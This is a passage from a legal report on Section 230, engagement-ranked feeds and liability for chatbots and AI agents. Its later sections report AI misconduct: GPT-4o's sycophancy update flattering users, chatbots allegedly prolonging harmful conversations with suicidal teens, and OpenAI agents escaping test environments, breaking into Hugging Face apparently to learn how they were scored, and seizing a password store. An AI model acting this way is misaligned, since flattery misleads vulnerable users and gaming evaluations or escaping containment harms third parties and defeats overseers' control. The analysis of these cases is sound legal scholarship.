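The ruling closest to the girl's case is *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026), which the Ninth Circuit decided in April. Two Rohingya women from Myanmar alleged that Facebook had helped to cause the violence that drove them from their homes, and sought at least $150 billion for themselves and others. They said that Facebook's 2009 ranking favoured hateful posts because people react to them, and that users then learned from the likes and comments to write more. The court illustrated the theory with two posts, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. The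 false story draws more angry comments, so the ranking spreads it further, and its author stops posting recipes. In the girl's case, the diet video outranks the running plan in the same way.

The court accepted this account for the sake of argument and still dismissed the case. It held that recommending posts to maximize engagement is publishing. It also held that Meta had not helped to create the hateful posts, since its algorithm treated them like any others. The formula in the example doesn't take a video's content into account either, so the girl would probably lose a claim about how videos were ranked for her in a federal court in California.

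All three judges nonetheless thought that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, compared a service that recommends posts to a direct marketer, a matchmaker or a recruiter. Judge Ryan Nelson, who had written the main opinion, added that a product liability claim need not treat a company as a publisher, although he doubted that Facebook was a product. He wanted to wait for a case about a modern personalized feed before changing the rule, and the girl's case would be one. The plaintiffs in the Facebook case asked a larger panel of the court to rehear it, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

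### A company's own design and its own speech

Section 230 did not protect Snap in *Lemmon*, the 2021 case about a filter that displayed a driver's speed, because Snap had built the filter itself and could have removed it without altering users' messages. Plaintiffs who sue over infinite scroll and notifications rely on this reasoning. Meta disputed it when asking the judge to throw out the K.G.M. verdict, according to *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026).

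*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further by allowing a suit over the ranking itself. TikTok recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let her mother sue. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the month before that had described a platform's choices about what to display as expression. If a recommendation is TikTok's own expression, the Third Circuit reasoned, it is not information provided by another. The court suggested in a footnote that the case might have been different if the child had searched for the videos. The girl in this report's example searched for running plans rather than harmful content, which should help her case.

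Eric Goldman thinks *Anderson* is badly wrong. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, he argues that choosing and promoting material is part of publishing, as it is for book publishers. If Section 230 covered only the decision to host a post, he argues, it would protect little more than file storage such as Dropbox. He also rejects the idea that product claims are different. If a field guide says a poisonous mushroom is safe, a reader who sues over the defective "product" is suing over what the publisher printed.

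Goldman is right that *Moody* does not support the conclusion in *Anderson*. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter expresses a judgment by choosing it, but the reader still wrote the letter. This does not refute Katzmann's argument, however. The uploader provided the diet video, but the company produced the prediction that a fifteen-year-old who likes running would watch it. A claim about that prediction could fall outside the text of Section 230 whether or not the prediction counts as speech.

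In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks alleged that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Court ruled on the case the same day as *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which concerned an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. In *Taamneh*, it held unanimously that the social media companies being sued had not aided and abetted the attack. Their algorithms matched Islamic State videos with likely viewers in the same way as any other videos. The complaint in *Gonzalez* had much the same weakness, so the Court sent the case back without ruling on Section 230.

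*Taamneh* should not determine the outcome of the girl's case. The anti-terrorism statute in *Taamneh* makes a defendant liable only if it knowingly gave a wrongdoer substantial help, whereas the girl would accuse the company of being careless towards her, its own user.

### The video or the formula?

Lawyers for injured users often say they object to the design, not the content. We can test that claim on four of the safer designs for the imaginary app by asking whether the company could adopt each one without judging what any video contains.

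| Change | Where the diet video ends up | Must the company judge content? |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour daily limit | Still first | No |
| Lower weights on comments and minutes | Second | No |
| Penalty for dangerous dieting | Last | Yes |
| Chronological feed | Absent, unless someone she follows posts or shares it | No |

The penalty is the most precise of the four remedies, but Section 230 blocks it most clearly, because the company would have to monitor other people's videos. The other three would be easier to defend in court.

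So a court can separate the objective from the videos when it considers what the company should have done, but separating them as causes is much harder. The earlier figures were 1,000 serious injuries a year under the present formula and 600 under the alternative. Suppose that if nobody uploaded dangerous videos, there would be 450 under the present formula and 420 under the alternative.

| | Usual videos | No dangerous videos |
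|---|---|---|
| Present formula | 1,000 | 450 |
| Alternative formula | 600 | 420 |

With the usual videos, changing the formula prevents 400 injuries. With the dangerous videos removed, the same change prevents 30, perhaps because some users get more sleep. About 370 of the 400 injuries therefore depend on both the formula and the dangerous videos. On these figures, if a court compensates only the harm that the formula would cause whatever people watched, it leaves out more than nine-tenths of the formula's harm.

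The Ninth Circuit used both approaches in *Doe 1*. It considered what duty the plaintiffs wanted to impose, but also relied on the fact that their harm came from the content of posts. A claim that the girl should have had a chronological feed is strong under the duty approach but weak under the harm approach. The duty approach fits the statute better, because Section 230 concerns how a claim treats the company, not what caused the injury. But plaintiffs can recast almost any complaint about a harmful post as a complaint about the ranking that displayed it. If that were enough to avoid Section 230, a company could lose its protection just by putting posts in some order other than newest first.

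### No appeal before trial

Judge Gonzalez Rogers let many of the states' and school districts' claims go forward despite Section 230. Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on Section 230 before the federal trials began, but it refused on 10 August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In federal court, a party normally gets one appeal, after the final judgment. A narrow exception allows an earlier appeal when a ruling conclusively decides an important question that is separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later.

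Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which protects a company only from losing. An appeal after the trial is therefore good enough, because an appeals court can still overturn a wrong judgment. Immunity from suit, which some government officials have, is a right not to stand trial. Those officials can appeal immediately because a trial would destroy that right.

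Meta had cited a clause that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read this as an ordinary rule that federal law overrides state law, and noted that Congress is explicit when it means to grant immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016. Nguyen added that Gonzalez Rogers had not made a final decision on the matter. Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical of the failure-to-warn claims and had let them continue only "for now".

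The ruling made delay harder for Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the court also refused to pause the states' trial. Meta settled with the states 16 days later. A settlement usually ends the case before an appeals court can rule, so Section 230's reach could stay uncertain for years if companies keep settling. According to Stanciuc, the first school-district trials will not start until February 2027. The K.G.M. appeals in California's state courts may produce an answer sooner.

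The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about small services than about Meta. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will take down users' posts to avoid the cost of defending lawsuits they would eventually win. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) that Section 230's main benefit is ending weak lawsuits early and cheaply. Without it, large companies could afford to win the same cases on First Amendment grounds, but a hobbyist's forum could not.

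That is a good argument for early dismissal, which the August ruling still allows. A trial judge can dismiss a case at the start, as Gonzalez Rogers did with parts of this one, and the Ninth Circuit continues to apply Section 230 in ordinary cases. In the autumn it rejected a Canadian news site's claim over a cancelled Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. The August ruling burdens services whose trial judge wrongly refuses to dismiss. There may be few of them, but one trial could bankrupt a small site. A judge can also permit an early appeal on a disputed legal question, though Gonzalez Rogers denied Meta's request for one after an earlier ruling.

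The Supreme Court has shown little interest in intervening. In 2025 it declined to hear Section 230 cases about the dating app Grindr and the anonymous messaging app Yolo. The docket page *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) records another petition in February, from a Ninth Circuit case about videos of child sexual abuse on Twitter. By early December the Court had still not decided whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

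### Does an engagement-ranked feed express anything?

Even if Section 230 were repealed, the company could still invoke the First Amendment. The amendment restricts governments, but since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied it to private lawsuits too, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the state's power to punish that speech.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion said that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own content standards to decide what appears in a feed and in what order. But a footnote said the opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online, without regard to content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted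 that an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like, as the formula in the example does.

California's SB 976, a 2024 law, has become the main test of this question. A company that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's consent to provide an "addictive feed", which is one that selects or ranks user-generated posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Companies must let parents limit time on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day. From January 2027, companies will also have to assess users' ages. Feeds can still respond to a search or show accounts the user has asked for. The girl could follow the physiotherapist and see every running plan, but without a parent's consent the app could not rank videos by what it predicts she will click on.

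NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law first and mostly lost. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit left the feed rules in force. It reasoned that some feeds may express a platform's own message while others only reflect users' preferences, so each company would have to present evidence about its own feed. The court did block a rule on hiding like counts, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025).

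Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and asked Judge Edward Davila to suspend the feed rules while their cases continued. He refused on 5 August, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026). Each company had described its feed as conveying, roughly, that the company thinks the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the companies don't decide this themselves but rely on a model that predicts what will keep the user engaged, and that the result is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. The companies pointed out that their employees had chosen engagement as the objective, but Davila did not think this made the feeds expressive.

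The girl looked for running plans and got diet videos because other users with similar histories had watched them, so the image of a mirror is not quite right. Davila quotes a better argument for the same result from EPIC's brief, that the algorithms evaluate users and not messages. The weights of 1, 5 and 0.5 would be the same even if every video were in a language that nobody at the company could read. EPIC (2026) therefore calls maximizing engagement a "content-agnostic" choice.

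Masnick replies that a recommendation is an opinion, and that an opinion does not lose protection because an algorithm delivers it. Newspapers also choose stories that sell, and the First Amendment protects a tabloid even if its owner cares only about circulation. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but a tabloid's editors know what they are printing, whereas nobody at the imaginary company knew that the feed was recommending a 500-calorie diet to a runner.

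Writing for EFF, Mackey (2026) argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that the law violates teenagers' own rights by keeping them from receiving other users' posts through recommendations unless their parents agree. The right to receive speech does not depend on whether the feed is the company's speech, so this argument could succeed even if Davila is right about the feeds. It is strongest for a teenager who cannot ask a parent, such as a gay boy whose parents would disapprove of what he wants to read. He could still search for it, but only if he knew what to search for.

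The dispute is now before the Ninth Circuit. Meta has complained that the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026)). Later in August, Davila refused to block the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would harm them irreparably (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September, the companies made the same request to the appeals court (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)).

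A win for California would help the girl only in part. SB 976 does not mention diets or any other subject, and courts are much more suspicious of rules that target speech for its content. If a jury held the company liable for failing to push down diet videos, the company would argue that the verdict punished it for distributing a lawful point of view. Her lawyers could cite a 1975 case in which the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenage listeners racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. They forced another driver off the road. But in 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a young man to kill himself. The company aimed its feed at one girl and kept adjusting it to her reactions, which makes the feed even less like a song than the contest was, but the company never told her to do anything.

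Both sides' positions contain some tension. The company would argue that the videos are other people's speech under Section 230 and that the ranking is its own speech under the First Amendment. If the girl relied on *Anderson*, she would have to argue that the ranking is the company's speech but that the First Amendment does not protect it. Each side has a consistent alternative. The company can adopt Goldman's view that curating other people's speech is publishing, which both laws protect. The girl can argue, as in *Lemmon*, that the formula is conduct, not speech. If courts accept Davila's account of engagement-ranked feeds, *Anderson* becomes less useful to her and *Lemmon* becomes more useful.

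### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties want to change Section 230, though they disagree about what should replace it. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal it after two years. They intend the delay to force technology companies to negotiate over a replacement. Jimmy Patronis, a Republican in the House of Representatives, has proposed repealing it outright.

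The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, is closer to the girl's claim. It would require large social media platforms to design and run their recommendation algorithms with reasonable care to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. Injured users could sue, and Section 230 would not protect a platform that broke this duty. The bill exempts chronological feeds and platforms with fewer than a million users, which partly answers Masnick's concern about small sites. The girl's lawyer would have to persuade a court that an eating disorder is a bodily injury.

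None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Courts have been changing the law faster. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complains that judges have gradually weakened the statute over the past three or four years while Congress has talked about changing it.

Repealing Section 230 would also do less than many of its supporters hope, because it would remove a defence without creating a claim. The girl would still have to prove carelessness and causation, and the company could still raise a First Amendment defence. The immediate effect would probably be on posts that have nothing to do with ranking, since a forum that was told a post was libellous would have a strong reason to delete it without checking whether it was true.

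### Text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided, and it defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot composes a diet plan, its developer seems at least partly responsible. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during oral argument in *Gonzalez*, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said that it does not cover generated text.

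A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user supplied the prompt. That argument is weak when the text is new, because no outside author wrote the sentences, and a user who asks for a healthy meal plan has not provided a plan for living on 500 calories a day. The argument is stronger when the software only extracts or shortens existing text. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit protected Google after its software automatically cut words from a web page, adding none of its own, and the resulting excerpt made it look as though a man had been involved in a case of indecency with a child.

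Many products fall between these cases. Suppose the app adds a generated summary above each video, and the one for the diet video reads "Doctor-approved way to get lean for running". The company could argue that it was passing on someone else's information if the uploader made that claim, but it could hardly argue this if the model invented the doctor. The screen would then contain a video that Section 230 probably covers, a ranking that courts disagree about, and a summary that Section 230 probably does not cover. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to remove Section 230 protection for claims involving generative AI, but their bill lapsed. In *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, the developer relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230.

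## Who is liable when a chatbot or AI agent does the harm?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company whose own model writes the harmful words, so families who sue chatbot makers face one fewer obstacle than the girl in the running example. They still have to prove that the chatbot was defective or its maker careless, and that this caused the harm. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim also has to work out which of several companies to sue, and negligence law may not cover the loss.

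### A reward for pleasing the user

The best-documented case of a chatbot's proxy going wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains a model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

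Approval is an imperfect proxy for usefulness, since people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the girl asks a chatbot whether she should eat 500 calories a day before a race. The main signal rates how sound each answer is, and the second predicts how much she will like it.

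| Answer | Main signal | Approval | Total, approval weighted 30% | Total, approval weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That would be dangerous. Please talk to a doctor." | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.695 | 0.625 |
| "What dedication! Here's how to start." | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.605 | 0.675 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than about 43% of the total. A developer could raise the weight on approval in small steps, see nothing wrong at 30% or 40%, and then find that the chatbot gives the flattering answer at 45%. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

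Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but the release process included no test for it, and the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI launched the update on 24 April, which it has since called "the wrong call", and began restoring the previous version four days later.

This is unusually good evidence for a plaintiff. The testers' warning bears on whether OpenAI was careless, and the previous version is an alternative design that OpenAI restored in about 24 hours. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the usual rule against using later repairs as evidence does not apply to strict product liability.

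However, OpenAI's account does not show that the update injured anyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million, so even a very rare effect could have hurt many people. But someone who became ill over several months can hardly blame a version that lasted less than a week.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had already licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

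In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as Garcia's objection to the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had made a similar distinction for social media, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot because conversation is most of what the product does.

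Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates the ruling, because Conway left the speech question open.

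Google's potential liability matters to anyone who supplies a developer with money, computers or technology. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google significantly helped to launch and sustain Character.AI and knew of the dangers. She also kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings, which do not bind other judges.

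### Raine and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google to market, and that the model's flattery, memory and human-like warmth, which OpenAI had built in, kept their son talking. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, but the conversations were never cut off. They later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards.

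Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so the failure that OpenAI has admitted cannot have contributed to his death. His parents must instead show that an earlier version of GPT-4o was defective. They also can't use the easiest alternative design, the version OpenAI restored in late April, because it was probably one that Adam had used.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by using it without his parents' consent and getting around its safeguards. The argument from the terms is weak, because minors can generally cancel their contracts and a company with many teenage users can foresee that some will ignore the rules. The referrals are ambiguous evidence, because they show both that a safeguard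 was working and that the system continued the conversation each time it detected the danger.

Causation is a more serious defence. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so the defendant's carelessness did not count as its legal cause, although they have made exceptions. OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The Raines could reply that they accuse OpenAI of making their son worse, whereas Nally's parents accused the counsellors of failing to help.

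Many similar suits followed. In one of the first, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

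Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from the Lebanese family, had no history of mental illness. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led Mathias to believe that life was suffering. A filter that looks for talk of self-harm could easily miss a discussion of philosophy, so this case may test how far a developer must look for danger in conversations that seem harmless.

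Tech Justice Law (2026) filed the Habib suit in October, along with two suits for survivors. The survivors, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. In some states, it is harder to bring a claim for psychological injury without physical injury. A federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

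State governments have also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General filed suit against the company and Altman in June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law, and eight more states sued the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims resemble the ones Meta had just settled.

The suits differ in how far they blame the objective that the developer trained its system to maximize.

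| Suit | Main fault alleged | Is it about the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Human-like characters and weak protection for minors | Not mainly |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Flattery and false intimacy that prolonged use, rushed testing | Partly |
| Habib v. OpenAI | Poor safeguards in a product that maximizes engagement | Partly |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Flattery as a design feature, false assurances to the public | Partly |
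| British Columbia v. OpenAI | Failure to report violent activity by a user who later attacked a school | No |

Most plaintiffs who blame the objective name engagement, but OpenAI's own account identifies approval as the proxy. OpenAI does not list time spent on ChatGPT among the things its rewards measure, but it does name "usage patterns" among the figures it checks when it tests a new version on some users. Engagement could therefore have influenced which versions OpenAI released, even if OpenAI never trained a model to increase it. Internal records should show whether that happened.

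Florida's lawyers call flattery a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI replies in effect that its published guidelines discourage flattery and that the model drifted away from them. This reply is self-serving, but it fits the technical account, and a court that accepts it could still find the company careless. Plaintiffs improve their chances of punitive damages by alleging that OpenAI chose flattery deliberately, but they may not be able to prove it.

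Suits over users' crimes raise the separate question of when a developer must protect other people from a user. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, but it can scan every conversation automatically. If its software flags a plan for violence, the company will struggle to argue that it could not have known about the plan.

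### The attack on Hugging Face

A chatbot mostly endangers its user, but an agent can harm people who have never heard of its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and judged in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. If METR is right, this was specification gaming that harmed a third party, since OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills and the agents instead sought information about the scoring.

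California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the state's reasons for calling the attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It allegedly knew that its models could turn destructive and deceptive to finish a task, yet during testing it left out or removed the safeguards that its public models have. In the weeks before the attack, the state alleges, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

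OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists further targets from the complaint, including the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained control of the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

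The state has not yet proved any of this, but its argument on foreseeability is strong. Developers test hacking agents in isolated environments because the agents might attack someone outside, so a break-in at another company is the kind of harm that isolation is meant to prevent. The removal of safeguards is weaker evidence of carelessness, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. The case for carelessness depends mainly on whether the test was isolated well enough and whether anyone was monitoring it.

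The first of the state's two legal theories is public nuisance, which California has used successfully before. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld an order that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it knowing the danger. But a nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and one attack on one company might not. That is probably why the state emphasizes the 80 incidents and the continuing threat to anything connected to the internet.

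The second theory is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by testing unsafely and giving misleading assurances that it kept its tests under strict control. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a finding of deception would not prove that the testing itself was careless.

California wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counts 80 incidents, or $25 billion if it counts 10 million misled customers.

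OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed comparable break-ins by their own models during tests. OpenAI also points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

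That is a weak defence, though it is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though hardly any tugboat company supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The other labs' incidents also make the next one easier to foresee, though they count for less in judging OpenAI's conduct in July if the labs had not yet disclosed them.

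Nonprofits have sued too. In September, one sued over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In November, four others jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits may meet this condition, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court counted the staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss.

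### Harm before anyone sells a product

Hugging Face probably could not have sued OpenAI for a defective product. Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had not distributed the experimental models. Oddly, a developer could therefore face strict liability for the finished model, with its safeguards on, but not for a more dangerous version it has not released.

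Negligence law still applies, because people who create a risk owe a duty of care whether or not they sell anything. Such a case is simpler in one respect than a claim over a released product. OpenAI trained the models, wrote the tasks, built the test environment and ran the agents, so it cannot shift the blame to a customer. Some scholars would treat such tests like blasting, where a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

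Lawsuits over testing could also discourage developers from monitoring their agents. California's lawyers cite the 80 incidents as proof of danger, but the state has that number only because OpenAI counted them.

### Developer, deployer or user?

After release, more parties are involved. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent that broke into a wholesaler's website to find the price of a lamp was part of shop-management software sold by one company and built on another company's model. The wholesaler could sue the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into the software and decided what tools the agent could use, or the shopkeeper who gave the agent the task.

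A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

An employer's liability for its employees is a poor analogy for the shopkeeper's liability. Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, so by analogy the shopkeeper would pay. But the rule requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and under the third Restatement of Agency, from 2006, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The shopkeeper also lacks an employer's control, since only the developer can retrain the model.

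Hired workers are a better comparison. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured a man by driving it carelessly. The House of Lords held the authority liable because it controlled how the driver worked the crane, even though the hirer told him what to lift. The shopkeeper likewise decides what the agent should find out, while the developer and deployer determine how it does this.

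A business that provides a chatbot to its own customers has more control. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge accepted that the software company could count as the employers' agent under discrimination law because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants.

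Under ordinary negligence, each party is liable for its own carelessness, and whether it was careless depends on what it could have known and done. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's tasks ends in a break-in. A shopkeeper who gives the agent ten tasks a day would see a break-in about every 27 years, while a developer whose model handles 50 million tasks a day would see 500 daily. The shopkeeper has no practical way to discover the danger and usually shouldn't have to pay for it, unless they switched off a setting that made the agent ask for permission or told it to get the price by any means necessary.

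Once a jury divides the blame, state law determines who bears the loss if one party can't pay. Say the break-in costs the wholesaler $100,000, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the shopkeeper. In California, the wholesaler can collect all of its financial loss from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. In states where each party owes only its own share, the wholesaler gets $70,000 if the deployer is bankrupt.

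Contracts can change who ultimately pays. A developer's standard terms may cap what it owes the deployer and require the deployer to reimburse it for other people's claims. The wholesaler never agreed to those terms and can still sue the developer. But the deployer would then have to reimburse the developer's $60,000 on top of paying its own $30,000, unless a court refused to enforce the clause. This puts most of the cost on a company that cannot retrain the model and weakens the developer's reason to fix the model. Small deployers usually have to accept the terms they are offered, though large ones can bargain for better.

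Terms of use are a weaker defense against claims by injured people. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital form in which patients gave up the right to sue for negligence, partly because patients needed treatment and could not negotiate. Many chatbot users can't negotiate either, though a court might think they need the service less.

### When the victim has lost only money

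The wholesaler's negligence claim is also weak because American courts generally do not let a stranger recover in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge methane leak had driven thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, even though the loss was foreseeable. It saw no sensible way to limit such claims, since the shops' suppliers, and the suppliers' suppliers, had lost money too.

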